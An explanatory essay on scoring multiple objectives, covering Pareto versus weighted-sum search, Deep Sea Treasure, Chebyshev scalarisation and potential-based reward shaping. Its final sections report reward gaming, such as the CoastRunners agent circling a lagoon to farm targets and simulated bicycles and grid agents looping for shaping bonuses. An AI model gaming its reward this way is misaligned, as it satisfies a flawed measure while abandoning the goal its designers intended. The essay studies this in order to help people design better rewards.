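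Badran and Rockett separated the two on a parity problem with six inputs and a population of 100. With crossover alone, the population collapsed every time, in one version within about ten generations. Crossover makes a one-node tree when it replaces one whole parent with a single leaf from the other, and two one-node parents can only produce more one-node trees. Adding mutation prevented the collapse, even with no diversity mechanism. However, they mutated every child by replacing a branch with a new random one, far more mutation than the zombie study used.

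Mutation only partly solves the problem. Liu and colleagues ran NSGA-II with mutation on symbolic regression, the search for a formula that fits a set of data. In their main example, one-node formulas always made up more than 30 per cent of the population, and formulas with more than 20 nodes hardly appeared. Yet larger parents produced accurate children more often than smaller ones did, so the small formulas were taking up places without contributing much to later progress.

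To address this, they limit how many formulas of each size survive, based on how often parents of that size have recently produced children with above-median accuracy. On ten data sets, this version equalled or beat seven existing multi-objective methods in almost all comparisons. Other researchers address the problem by comparing programs on weighted mixtures of accuracy and size, and they change the weights during the run. With Pareto selection the designer doesn't have to choose c, but some of the fixes for its problems require a similar choice.

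### When the designer already knows the weights

A designer who knows the weights can either search for the best weighted score directly or run a Pareto search and then use the weights to pick one solution from the resulting front. The weighted search seems the natural choice, because a Pareto search spends effort on compromises that nobody wants. In *The Weights can be Harmful*, Chen and Li (2022) sampled 29 software engineering papers that assumed known weights, and 25 of them used a weighted search. Chen and Li tested which approach gives the better weighted score.

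They used 38 systems and projects, which covered three kinds of problem:

- **Configuration tuning (10 systems):** choosing settings for software such as compilers and databases, for example to reduce both delay and memory use.
- **Service composition (13 workflows):** choosing a set of web services that is both fast and cheap.
- **Release planning (15 projects):** choosing which requested features to put in the next version, given their cost and their importance to users.

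Thirty of the systems had two objectives and eight had three. With two objectives, Chen and Li tried nine pairs of weights, from (0.1, 0.9) to (0.9, 0.1). With three, they tried equal weights and three settings that each gave one objective a weight of 0.8. They compared the methods with equal numbers of evaluations and, separately, with equal running times. The budgets ranged from 300 to 50,000 evaluations, and from under a second to almost four hours. They set the budgets so that the methods had nearly stopped improving by the end, and ran every case 100 times.

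For the weighted side, they tried four search methods with four ways of normalising the objectives, and kept the best combination for each case. For the Pareto side, they used NSGA-II and, separately, MOEA/D, which covers the front by optimising many weighted sums at once. A method won a case if its result was better in more than half of the comparisons between individual runs. The table gives the results for two objectives.

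| Pareto method | Won | Won significantly | Lost | Lost significantly | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSGA-II | 421 | 377 | 75 | 38 | 44 |
| MOEA/D | 350 | 330 | 151 | 104 | 39 |

Pareto search with NSGA-II was significantly better in 70 per cent of the 540 cases. The abstract's figure of up to 77 per cent for "significantly better" results includes all of NSGA-II's wins, significant or not. The 540 cases are not independent tests, since each of the 30 systems appears 18 times under different weights and budgets, but NSGA-II still won more cases than it lost on 26 of the systems. Its lead was smaller with three objectives, where it won 34 of 64 cases and lost 20.

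### Why the weights harmed the search

Chen and Li illustrate one reason with five solutions to a problem with two objectives, both to be minimized. Under equal weights, the best achievable score is 4.

| Solution | First objective | Second objective | Score with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 1.25 | 5.125 |
| B | 8 | 2 | 5 |
| C | 7 | 2 | 4.5 |
| D | 6.5 | 3.5 | 5 |
| E | 5 | 5.5 | 5.25 |

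If the population has room for only four, a weighted search drops E, which has the worst score. But E is the closest of the five to the best achievable solution, and the others are clustered around a mediocre one. A Pareto search drops B instead, because C dominates it, and keeps E as a possible parent. Weights that work for choosing the final answer may therefore not work for choosing parents.

Normalisation caused further problems because the searches usually had to estimate each objective's range, either from the solutions found so far or from a preliminary search. A poor estimate changes how much a gain on one objective counts against a loss on another, so a weighted search can end at a good compromise other than the one the weights were meant to select. None of the four normalisation methods was consistently best.

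This also gave Pareto search an advantage in the comparison. Chen and Li calculated the final scores using the range of the best front found by all the methods together, which was not available to the weighted searches while they were running. A Pareto search does not use an exchange rate between the measures, so the rate can be set afterwards from the better estimate of the range. Designers who don't know the ranges would get the same benefit in practice, but those who know them in advance would probably benefit less.

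Chen and Li considered the measures for all of these problems direct indicators of quality. They left out test generation, the most common problem in the surveys they consulted, because tests that cover more of the code do not necessarily find more faults. Their result therefore concerns only the search. A Pareto search on a bad measure would still return solutions that do well on that measure.

### When the weighted sum is still the better choice

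The weighted search usually reached its own best result with less computation than Pareto search needed to match it. In service composition, though, Pareto search often needed fewer evaluations. Chen and Li recommend the weighted search when computation is limited, as in configuration tuning, where testing one setting means running the software. Comparing candidates also takes less computation in a weighted search. For n candidates and m objectives, the work grows in proportion to mn, compared with mn² for NSGA-II.

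Pareto search had the smallest advantage over a weighted score when the weights were extreme, such as (0.1, 0.9), and in release planning it often did worse under such weights. The best solution under these weights lies near one end of the Pareto front, but Pareto search spreads its population along the whole front. Crossover between distant parents is also less likely to produce a child near that end.

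A weighted sum also copes better with many objectives. If each measure is independent and random, the chance that one of two candidates dominates the other is 2 × (1/2)ᵐ, or one half with two measures and only 1 in 512 with ten. The following figures are the expected numbers of undominated candidates in a random population of 100:

| Measures | Undominated candidates out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 2 | 5 |
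| 3 | 14 |
| 5 | 44 |
| 10 | 94 |

Real measures are rarely independent. Dominance becomes even rarer when they conflict and more common when they rise together. Once nearly every candidate has rank 1, NSGA-II has to choose by crowding distance, which favors unusual candidates regardless of quality. Chen and Li cite research in which NSGA-II and MOEA/D failed completely on some problems with only four objectives. The zombie fitness function had nine terms, so Pareto selection over all nine would probably have given the search little guidance. A weighted sum would still rank every candidate, but the designer would have to set eight exchange rates between terms correctly.

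### Language models that evolve programs

*EvoMaestro* (2026) describes recent systems in which a language model performs mutation and crossover by editing one parent program or combining several. Each new program still receives one or more scores, and if there are several, the designer has to decide how they affect selection.

Google Cloud's *Quantify the optimization target* recommends starting with a weighted sum of rescaled metrics when using AlphaEvolve, Google's program-search system. Google Cloud's *Scoring approaches* explains that a single objective is easier to understand and debug. A designer can instead return several named scores. AlphaEvolve then keeps the best program on each metric, maintains a Pareto front, and draws parents from programs that are strong on different metrics. Google Cloud advises using no more than three to five metrics, because with more, almost every program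 is undominated and the search loses direction.

*ShinkaEvolve* (2025) ranks programs by a single fitness value but also stores each program's other metrics and shows them to the language model that writes the next version. In classical genetic programming, a fast but inaccurate program and a slow but accurate one can have the same fitness, and mutation treats them alike. A language model given the separate metrics can try to improve the weak one.

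The open-source system OpenEvolve advertises "automatic Pareto optimization", but an example in its documentation chooses which of two programs to keep by comparing a "combined score". It compares only programs in the same cell of a grid, which can group programs by features such as code length. When the grid groups them by length, a short program doesn't have to outscore a long one to survive, so the grid preserves some of the variety that a Pareto front would.

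Weights can also impose a strict order of priority. Google Cloud gives the example of a program that plays matches in a tournament. Counting only wins produces many ties, so the designer adds a smaller term for points:

score = matches won + w × (points scored ÷ points possible)

If w is below 1, an extra win counts for more than any number of points. With w at 0.5, a program with four wins and 30 per cent of the points scores 4.15, and one with three wins and 90 per cent scores 3.45. With w at 5, the first program scores 5.5 and the second 7.5, and the search begins to favour programs that collect points at the expense of winning.

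Google Cloud guards against programs that exploit the score mainly by keeping correctness out of the sum. A program that gives wrong answers gets a failing score, no matter how fast it is or how few resources it uses. This suits a search that starts from a working program and tries to improve it, but it would not have worked in the parity experiments, where every program on the way to a solution gave some wrong answers.

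## Deep Sea Treasure: compromises that no weights can find

Chen and Li's weighted searches often missed the solution that scored highest under their own weights, which a better search could have found. In some problems, though, a sensible compromise never gets the highest weighted score, whatever the weights, so even a perfect search would not return it. The standard example in reinforcement learning is Deep Sea Treasure, a small game that Vamplew and colleagues proposed in 2011 for testing multi-objective algorithms.

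### Ten treasures and one jump

A submarine starts in the top left corner of a grid 10 cells wide and 11 deep. It can move up, down, left or right, and the run ends when it reaches one of ten treasures. Treasures further away are worth more, but each step subtracts one point from the time score. Cassimon, Eyckerman and colleagues (2021), in *A Review of the Deep Sea Treasure Problem*, count only 60 cells that the submarine can reach. They also prove that any run that hits a wall or fails to find a treasure is dominated by another run, which leaves only the shortest route to each treasure.

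| Treasure | Steps | Value it would need to tie for first place |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | – |
| 2 | 3 | 14.7 |
| 3 | 5 | 28.3 |
| 5 | 7 | 42.0 |
| 8 | 8 | 48.8 |
| 16 | 9 | 55.7 |
| 24 | 13 | 83.0 |
| 50 | 14 | 89.8 |
| 74 | 17 | 110.3 |
| 124 | 19 | – |

Every treasure that is worth more takes longer to reach, so none of the ten routes dominates another. They all belong to the Pareto front, and non-dominated sorting would give them all rank 1. Now suppose the designer uses a weighted sum, with a weight w between 0 and 1:

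score = w × treasure − (1 − w) × steps

The nearest treasure, worth 1, scores 2w − 1, and the furthest, worth 124, scores 143w − 19. These scores are equal when w = 18/141, or about 0.128. Below that weight the submarine should take the nearest treasure, and above it the furthest. No weight gives any of the other eight the highest score. At w = 0.13, for example, the treasure worth 50 scores −5.68, compared with −0.74 for the nearest treasure and −0.41 for the furthest.

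Tuning this weight by trial and error is frustrating. The submarine keeps collecting the smallest treasure as the designer gradually raises the weight on treasure, then suddenly heads for the far corner of the map instead. Smaller changes to the weight only show more precisely where this switch happens.

### Why the middle treasures never win

A graph with steps along the bottom and treasure up the side shows the reason. At a given weight, all the points with the same score lie on a straight line, which rises by (1 − w)/w units of treasure for each step. This slope is the amount of treasure that makes up for one extra step, so changing the weight tilts the line. The best route is the last available point the line touches as it slides up and to the left, towards more treasure and fewer steps.

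A rubber band stretched around all the points would trace their convex hull. The sliding line can stop only at points on this boundary, which are called supporting or supported points. In Deep Sea Treasure, the part of the band that faces the good corner of the graph runs straight from the treasure worth 1 to the treasure worth 124. The other eight points lie below it, in a dent that the line can't reach. The last column of the table gives the height of the band above each point. The treasure worth 50 would have to be worth almost 90 before any weight could select it.

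The same result follows from a little algebra. The straight line between the two extreme treasures passes through a point with 14 steps and 89.8 units of treasure. This point is a mixture of 5/18 of the nearest treasure and 13/18 of the furthest, so its score is the same mixture of their scores. It also beats the treasure worth 50 at any positive w, since it has the same number of steps and more treasure. At least one of the two extremes must score as well as their mixture, so at least one of them beats the treasure worth 50 too. (When w is 0, only steps count and the nearest treasure wins.)

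Researchers call a front convex where it bulges outwards and non-convex, or concave, where it curves inwards, as it does here. The shape depends on the treasure values as well as the map. Cassimon and colleagues mention a version of the game in which other researchers changed the values to make the front convex. The partial program in the previous section's example was also on a concave part of its front, so no size penalty could select it.

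How often this happens in practice is less clear. *Survey of multi-objective optimization methods for engineering* (Marler and Arora, 2004) describes non-convex fronts as relatively uncommon, citing Das and Dennis. The survey covers engineering problems with continuous variables, where a designer can usually adjust a solution slightly. A search over game characters or programs compares a finite set of candidates, and if a candidate falls even slightly below the line between two others, no weights will select it.

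### Even weights give uneven choices

Designers who don't know which weights they want often try a range of them, such as 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on to 1, and then choose among the results. Das and Dennis (1997), in *A Closer Look at Drawbacks of Minimizing Weighted Sums of Objectives*, explain why this can work badly even when the front is convex and every point on it is reachable. Each weight selects the point where the front has a particular slope, so evenly spaced weights do not generally produce evenly spaced points along the front.

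Take an invented driver whose speed x can be anything from 0 to 1 and whose comfort is 1 − x². This front bulges outwards. The score wx + (1 − w)(1 − x²) is highest at x = w/(2 − 2w), or at full speed if that formula gives more than 1. Eleven evenly spaced weights produce these speeds:

| w | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 0 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1 |

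The last four weights all give the same driver, and none of the weights gives a speed between 0.75 and 1. Raising the speed from 0 to 0.1 takes an increase of 0.167 in w, but raising it from 0.9 to 1 takes only 0.024. To get evenly spaced speeds, the designer would therefore need very unevenly spaced weights, and can't work those out without already knowing the shape of the front.

*Multiobjective Optimization (II)*, a set of lecture slides by Alfaris for a course at MIT, compares ways of spreading solutions along a convex front, including the weighted sum and normal-boundary intersection, a method developed by Das and Dennis. Normal-boundary intersection draws a straight line between the two extreme solutions, marks evenly spaced points along it, and searches outwards from each point at right angles to the line. Each method produced 17 solutions, but the variance of the gaps between neighbouring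 solutions was more than a thousand times as large for the weighted sum. Normal-boundary intersection took 2.43 seconds, compared with 1.71 for the weighted sum. It can also find solutions in dents in the front, but its results need checking, because in a second, non-convex example it returned a dominated solution in each of four trials.

Another approach keeps the weighted sum but chooses the weights more carefully. The roboticists Botros, Wilde and colleagues compute a limited set of weights whose best solutions closely approximate the best solution for any other weights. This wastes fewer runs, but it can't recover the eight middle treasures, since no weights lead to them.

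### What weights can express

According to Marler and Arora, the best solution under a weighted sum with positive weights is always Pareto optimal. However, some Pareto-optimal solutions, including the eight middle treasures, are not selected by any weights. A designer who gets a Pareto-optimal result from a weighted search therefore cannot tell from this whether a more suitable one exists.

Marler and Arora also list many ways to choose weights, such as ranking the objectives or comparing them two at a time. None guarantees an acceptable result, and the designer may have to change the weights and search again.

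Marler and Arora credit Messac with identifying a deeper limitation, which is that the weights must change with the values of the objectives to represent somebody's preferences accurately. Constant weights fix one exchange rate between time and treasure for the whole map, but a salvage crew might give up much more time for its first 50 units of treasure than for the next 50.

The designer can express this with a bent measure like those in the zombie study, for example by counting treasure only up to 50. The treasures worth 74 and 124 then earn no more than the one worth 50, and they take longer. This cap moves the points on the graph, so the treasure worth 50 scores highest whenever w is above 13/62, or about 0.21.

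A hard limit on one measure can also select solutions in the dent. If the submarine must collect as much treasure as it can within 14 steps, it should take the treasure worth 50, and other limits select each of the other treasures. Marler and Arora warn that badly chosen limits may leave no solution. They also note that the answer may be only weakly Pareto optimal, meaning no other solution is better on every objective, though one may be better on some and equal on the rest. With a limit of 16 steps, for example, a submarine that wastes two steps on its way to the treasure worth 50 meets the limit and brings back the same treasure as one that goes straight there.

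### Scoring by the worst shortfall

Chebyshev scalarisation (also spelled Tchebycheff) keeps the weights but replaces the sum. It starts from a utopia point, which combines the best value of each measure, even though no single solution usually achieves them all. For the submarine this would be 124 units of treasure in one step. The score is the largest weighted shortfall from that point, and lower scores are better:

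C(x) = max over i of wᵢ × (zᵢ − fᵢ(x))

Here fᵢ(x) is the value of measure i for candidate x, and zᵢ is the utopia value for that measure. With weight w on treasure, the submarine's score is the larger of w × (124 − treasure) and (1 − w) × (steps − 1). At w = 0.15, the treasure worth 50 has weighted shortfalls of 11.1 for treasure and 11.05 for time, so it scores 11.1. The treasure worth 124 scores 15.3 because it takes so long to reach, and the treasure worth 1 scores 18.45. No other treasure scores lower than 11.1, so the compromise wins.

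Each of the ten treasures wins for some interval of weights. The table gives these intervals for the raw measures and for the measures divided by their ranges, which are 123 units of treasure and 18 steps.

| Treasure | Winning w, raw measures | Winning w, rescaled measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 0.016 | 0 to 0.100 |
| 2 | 0.016 to 0.032 | 0.100 to 0.183 |
| 3 | 0.032 to 0.047 | 0.183 to 0.253 |
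| 5 | 0.047 to 0.056 | 0.253 to 0.287 |
| 8 | 0.056 to 0.065 | 0.287 to 0.320 |
| 16 | 0.065 to 0.100 | 0.320 to 0.432 |
| 24 | 0.100 to 0.115 | 0.432 to 0.470 |
| 50 | 0.115 to 0.178 | 0.470 to 0.596 |
| 74 | 0.178 to 0.265 | 0.596 to 0.711 |
| 124 | 0.265 to 1 | 0.711 to 1 |

The units still matter. With raw measures, eleven evenly spaced weights would find only four treasures, because eight of the weights select the treasure worth 124, and the treasures worth 16 and 24 tie at a weight of 0.1. Rescaling the measures raises the number found to at least seven.

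Chebyshev scoring also depends only on the worst shortfall. At w = 0.12 the treasure worth 50 scores 11.44, all of it due to time. A treasure worth 40 at the same distance would get the same score, although it is worse. Marler and Arora describe a standard way to break such ties, which is to add a small multiple of the sum of all the shortfalls to the score. They cite a suggestion that a multiplier between 0.0001 and 0.01 is normally enough.

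This rule causes a further problem in reinforcement learning. Because a weighted sum adds up step by step, an agent that uses one can choose its next move by looking only at the rewards still to come. A maximum doesn't split up this way. Suppose a submarine uses w = 0.15 and sets out for the treasure worth 50. After eight steps it could be six steps from that treasure, nine from the one worth 74 and eleven from the one worth 124. If it now compares only what lies ahead with the same utopia point, the treasures score 11.1, 7.5 and 8.5, so it changes course for the one worth 74, which has the lowest score. Two steps later it prefers the one worth 124. It ends up at an extreme because these comparisons leave out the time it has already spent.

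### Learning the treasures from experience

Experiments with learning agents confirm the jump between the two extremes, but their results for the Chebyshev rule are mixed. In *Scalarized Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Van Moffaert, Drugan and Nowé tested both rules with Q-learning, a method in which the agent keeps a table estimating the future reward of each action in each state. Their version stores a separate estimate for each objective and combines the estimates with one of the two rules to pick an action. Across eleven weight settings, the weighted sum found two of the ten treasures and the Chebyshev rule found eight.

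Shah and Jeewa (2025) repeated the comparison in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (multi-objective reinforcement learning) and added Pareto Q-learning. For each action in each cell, this method stores a set of undominated outcomes that the agent could still reach, rather than combining the objectives into one number. From the starting cell, for example, moving down leads only to the treasure worth 1, while moving right leaves the other treasures reachable. The agent can therefore learn the whole front in one training run.

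For the two scalarised methods, Shah and Jeewa trained a separate agent for each of eleven weights, for 400,000 steps each. They ran everything with ten random seeds and averaged the results:

| Indicator | Weighted sum | Chebyshev | Pareto Q-learning | All ten treasures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions found | 2 | 3 | 9 | 10 |
| Hypervolume (higher is better) | 777.66 | 779.28 | 801.82 | 801.84 |
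| Sparsity (lower is better) | 343.79 | 259.81 | 10.02 | 8.76 |
| Distance from the front (lower is better) | 4.123 | 3.611 | 0.137 | 0 |

Hypervolume is the area of the graph that the solutions dominate, measured from a poor reference point. Sparsity reflects the gaps between neighbouring solutions. The last indicator averages the distance from each of the ten treasures to the nearest solution found.

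The weighted sum's hypervolume is surprisingly high, at 97 per cent of the maximum with only two solutions, mostly because of the reference point. Shah and Jeewa used a discount factor of 0.9, so each step counts for 10 per cent less than the one before and the total time penalty cannot exceed 10. But they measured the area from a time penalty of 50, which adds a large area to any set that includes the treasure worth 124. With a reference point at 10, the two extreme treasures would cover about 33 out of 57 units.

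The discount also explains why Pareto Q-learning appeared to miss a solution. A treasure reached on step n counts for 0.9ⁿ⁻¹ of its stated value, and the time penalty for n steps is 10 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) instead of n. Shah and Jeewa identify the missing outcome as (6.78, −7.46), which is the treasure with a stated value of 24. The treasure with a stated value of 16 gives (6.89, −6.13). This dominates the missing outcome because it has a higher discounted value and a smaller time penalty, so Pareto Q-learning correctly discarded the missing outcome.

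The published indicators support this reading. The hypervolume and sparsity in the last column match those calculated from all ten discounted treasures, and the sparsity that Shah and Jeewa report for Pareto Q-learning exactly matches that of the nine undominated ones. Pareto Q-learning therefore found all nine treasures on the discounted front. Van Moffaert and colleagues also used a discount of 0.9, and their Chebyshev agents almost never found the treasure worth 24. They attributed this to the spacing of the weights, but dominance is a simpler explanation.

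Even with discounting, the weighted sum finds only the two extreme treasures, because the others still lie below the line between them. Discounting only moves the weight at which the choice switches from one extreme to the other, from w = 0.128 to about 0.303. This matches the results of Van Moffaert and colleagues, whose agents settled on one policy for seven of the weights and another for the other four.

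The Chebyshev rule found eight treasures in one study and three in the other, perhaps partly because the researchers counted differently. Van Moffaert and colleagues credit a single agent with six treasures under one fixed weight, so they must have included policies that it held at different times during training. Shah and Jeewa counted the policies that the agents held at each test, and saw agents lose solutions they had found earlier. If so, much of the variety in the first study came from agents switching policies during training.

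The weighted sum did better than the Chebyshev rule in a second environment, Four-Room, where an agent collects three kinds of object and nobody knows the true front. The weighted sum found 12 solutions with a hypervolume of 71.38, compared with 9 solutions and 49 for Chebyshev. Shah and Jeewa could not run Pareto Q-learning in this environment because its tables would have been too large. A rule that can reach a dent in theory will not necessarily cover more of the front when a learning algorithm uses it.

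### Tossing a coin

All of this assumes that the submarine must follow one fixed route. Suppose it tosses a fair coin at the start, and goes to the treasure worth 1 on heads and the treasure worth 124 on tails. On average it collects 62.5 units of treasure in 10 steps, which is better on both measures than always going to the treasure worth 50, which takes 14 steps. With a biased coin that lands on tails 13 times out of 18, it averages 89.8 units and 14 steps, which is the point on the rubber band directly above the treasure worth 50.

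For each of the eight middle treasures, some coin beats it in this way. If only averages matter, those treasures are not on the front, and it is correct that the weighted sum never selects them.

Lu, Herman and Yu (2023) prove a general version of this result in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*. They show that the set of achievable average returns is always convex if a policy may choose its actions at random, so suitable weights can reach every point on its front. Researchers had believed for more than a decade that the set could have an irregular shape, and that weighted sums therefore missed part of the front.

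*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) gives a short proof. Each of a policy's average returns is a weighted sum of how often the policy takes each action in each state, where the weights are the rewards and later steps count for less. The possible frequencies form a convex set whose corners come from deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same state. The achievable returns therefore also form a convex set with flat sides.

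The proof applies only when every measure comes from the same simulation. A designer might instead want one policy to do well in several versions of a simulator, each with different physics. Grand-Clément shows that reaching the whole front may then require policies that use memory of past steps. Even finding the best policy for an equally weighted average of two versions is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently.

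A weighted sum can also reach a point on the front without selecting it. At w = 18/141, every coin has the same score, including one that always lands on heads. At any other weight, one of the two fixed routes is best. Lu and colleagues conclude that almost every weight leads to a corner of the achievable set, and that the exact weight for a flat side leaves the choice among its mixtures arbitrary. Many algorithms also favour deterministic policies, which excludes the mixtures from the start.

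Their algorithm, CAPQL, adds a bonus for randomness to the reward. The bonus is a strongly concave function of the action probabilities, which makes the flat sides curve outwards so that each weight has a single best mixture. Suppose the submarine chooses only between the two extreme treasures and earns a bonus of 5 times the entropy of that choice, a standard measure of randomness. It then goes for the far treasure 31 per cent of the time at w = 0.10, 65 per cent at 0.15 and 88 per cent at 0.20, so the designer can shift the mixture gradually by changing the weight. However, the bonus rewards randomness for its own sake, and in the full game it would also encourage random moves along the way.

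### When an average is not a compromise

A submarine that chooses by coin toss comes back with either 1 or 124, never with anything near the average of 62.5. Whether this matters depends on how people use the results. If a company sends out 100 submarines and pools what they find, it does better to toss a coin for each one, which should bring in about 6,250 units for 1,000 steps, than to send them all to the treasure worth 50, which brings in 5,000 for 1,400.

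Suppose one submarine has enough air for 15 steps, and its crew needs at least 40 units of treasure to pay its debts. The treasure worth 50 always meets both requirements. Each coin flip fails one of them, because one result brings back too little treasure and the other takes too long, even though the average result, 62.5 units in 10 steps, would easily meet both.

Cassimon and colleagues describe the two cases as different optimality criteria. The scalarised expected return averages the measures over many runs and then scores the averages. Their example is traffic-light control, where a policy runs repeatedly and has to do well consistently. The expected scalarised return scores each run and then averages the scores. Their example is a one-time search for the best neural network design. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) notes that, if random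 policies are allowed, the solutions found by weighted sums are enough to build an optimal policy for any scoring rule that increases with each objective. For the submarine, that guarantee holds when the rule scores averages, but not when it scores each run.

A weighted sum gives the same answer under either criterion, because the average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages. It therefore scores the coin the same as a submarine that reliably brings back 62.5 units in 10 steps. This is a serious limitation in driving, where alternating between timid and reckless trips is not the same as driving moderately on every trip. *Distributional Pareto-Optimal Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives autonomous driving as an example of a task where people care about the whole distribution of outcomes, and extends Pareto optimality to compare distributions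 instead of averages.

A designer who knows what a single run has to achieve can also add that requirement as a new measure. Suppose the submarine earns a bonus for each run that brings back at least 40 units within 15 steps. At w = 0.13, any bonus above 5.27 makes the treasure worth 50 the best choice, ahead of both extremes and every coin. The score is still a weighted sum, but it now includes whether each run met both targets, which can't be determined from the totals for treasure and steps.

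## A boat race and a bicycle: rewards for events that can be repeated

In Deep Sea Treasure, reaching a treasure ends the run, so the submarine can collect only one. Most events that designers count, such as hitting a target or moving closer to a goal, can happen many times in a run. If an event is rewarded every time, the total can exceed the reward for the goal it was meant to lead to. The highest-scoring behaviour may then be to repeat the event and never reach the goal.

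### The boat that never finished

In the boat-racing video game CoastRunners, players earn points by hitting targets along the route. The score does not directly reward progress around the course, although most people would take the aim to be finishing quickly, ahead of the other boats. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a reinforcement-learning agent that the company trained on this score. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly hit three targets, timing each lap to arrive just as they reappeared. Its boat kept catching fire, crashing into other boats and going the wrong way along the track.

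Its score was on average 20 per cent higher than that of human players, and higher than any score possible by completing the course in the normal way. The learning algorithm worked well, but the measure was flawed. OpenAI had included the game in an internal benchmark assuming that points would reflect the goal of finishing the race. That assumption probably holds for human players, who want to finish anyway.

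### The bicycle that rode in circles

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. Randløv (1998), in *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"), describes the balancing task, in which the agent's only feedback was a punishment when the bicycle fell over. The agent fell about 500 times on average before it learned to stay up for 1,000 seconds. Each fall ended the run, so the agent could receive the punishment only once per run.

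Randløv and Alstrøm at first rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) quotes their report that the bicycle rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

Suppose the agent earns one point for each metre it gets closer to a goal 1,000 metres away and loses nothing for moving away. If it rides in a circle with a radius of 50 metres, it gets 100 metres closer during half of each lap and 100 metres further away during the other half, so each lap earns 100 points. Ten laps earn as much as riding straight to the goal, apart from any reward for arriving, and every further lap adds another 100.

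Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, prove that an agent earns reward from a bonus of this kind on every route that ends where it began, provided the distance to the goal changes along the way. They also tested such a bonus on agents that had to cross a small grid through an opening in either a wall or a line of lava. The agents earned at most 1 point for reaching the goal and about 1 more from the bonus over the whole approach.

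None of the 20 agents trained with this bonus learned the task. In runs that reached the limit of 324 steps, they collected 11.0 to 11.5 bonus points. A round trip between two neighbouring squares takes six actions, including the turns, and earns at most 0.118 points, or 6.4 in a full run. The agents presumably found longer routes that wasted fewer actions on turning.

### When looping pays

A designer can estimate in advance whether looping will pay. Suppose a boat earns P points on the way to the finish and a bonus B for finishing, which ends the run. A loop earns r points every t seconds, and the time limit is T seconds. Looping for the whole run scores more than going straight to the finish when

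rT/t > B + P

In an invented race, the course holds 1,000 points, finishing adds a bonus of 500, and a loop yields 30 points every 6 seconds. The boat earns 1,500 points by finishing and 5 points a second by looping.

| Time limit | Looping earns | Finishing earns | Bonus needed for a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 seconds | 600 | 1,500 | none |
| 300 seconds | 1,500 | 1,500 | 500 |
| 600 seconds | 3,000 | 1,500 | 2,000 |
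| 3,600 seconds | 18,000 | 1,500 | 17,000 |

Raising B only moves the threshold. A bonus of 2,000 is enough for a ten-minute run but far too small for an hour, and no fixed bonus is enough if T can grow without limit. A designer who tests a score in short runs may therefore see no problem until the runs get longer.

The boat can also loop first and then finish. If the course takes 120 seconds and the limit is 600, the boat can loop for 480 seconds, earn 2,400 points, and then finish for another 1,500. This scores 3,900, more than either looping throughout or going straight to the finish. Raising B makes it more important to finish before time runs out, but leaving the loop earlier would still lower the score.

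Discounting gives the agent a reason to finish the race sooner, because a delayed bonus is worth less. If each second counts for 0.1 per cent less than the one before, looping forever is worth about 5,000 points, roughly as much as 1,000 seconds of looping without a discount. A large enough finishing bonus can exceed that, but a weaker discount requires a larger bonus.

### Rewarding changes in a potential

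Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a way to reward progress without making loops worthwhile. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, such as minus the distance to the goal. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives an extra reward of

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor. Ng and colleagues proved that adding F to the original reward does not change which policies are optimal. This method is called potential-based shaping.

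The proof adds up the extra rewards over a run that visits states s₀, s₁ and so on up to s_T:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels, as does every other term between the first and the last in this telescoping sum. If the potential is zero wherever a run can end, the total is −Φ(s₀). Every completed run from the same start gets this amount, whatever route it takes, so the extra reward can't change which policy is best. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) explains that the guarantee for finite runs depends on the potential being zero at the end.

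Without discounting, γ is 1 and a closed loop earns Φ(s₀) − Φ(s₀) = 0 in added reward. Klassen gives an example in which each step loses 1 point and reaching the goal earns 100. If a designer adds 3 points for each step towards the goal, going one step forward and one step back earns 2 − 1 = 1 point, and repeating this for long enough earns more than reaching the goal. If a step back also loses 3 points, the same pair earns 2 − 4 = −2, the same total as without the designer's additions.

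With discounting, an agent can earn a little by looping. When γ is 0.99, an agent that starts at a potential of −1 and returns there after six steps earns about 0.06. But if it loops forever, its discounted total only approaches 1, the amount it would have received for finishing.

Ng and colleagues also proved that no other kind of change is safe in every environment, except multiplying all the rewards by a positive number. A different bonus may be harmless in a particular game, but the designer needs to know something about that game to be sure.

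Potential-based shaping helps by giving the agent better initial estimates of future reward. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent receiving these shaping rewards makes the same updates as one that doesn't receive them but starts with the potential added to its estimates.

### What the theorem leaves unsolved

By the theorem, adding a potential-based reward doesn't change which behaviour is optimal, even when that behaviour is bad. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes the CoastRunners targets as a shaping reward that was not potential-based and so changed the optimal policy. That is fair if the original reward was for finishing the race, but OpenAI's agent learned from the game's own score, which mainly rewarded hitting the targets. Adding a potential-based reward for progress around the course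 would have left circling in the lagoon just as attractive. A designer would first have to reward finishing and remove the repeatable points.

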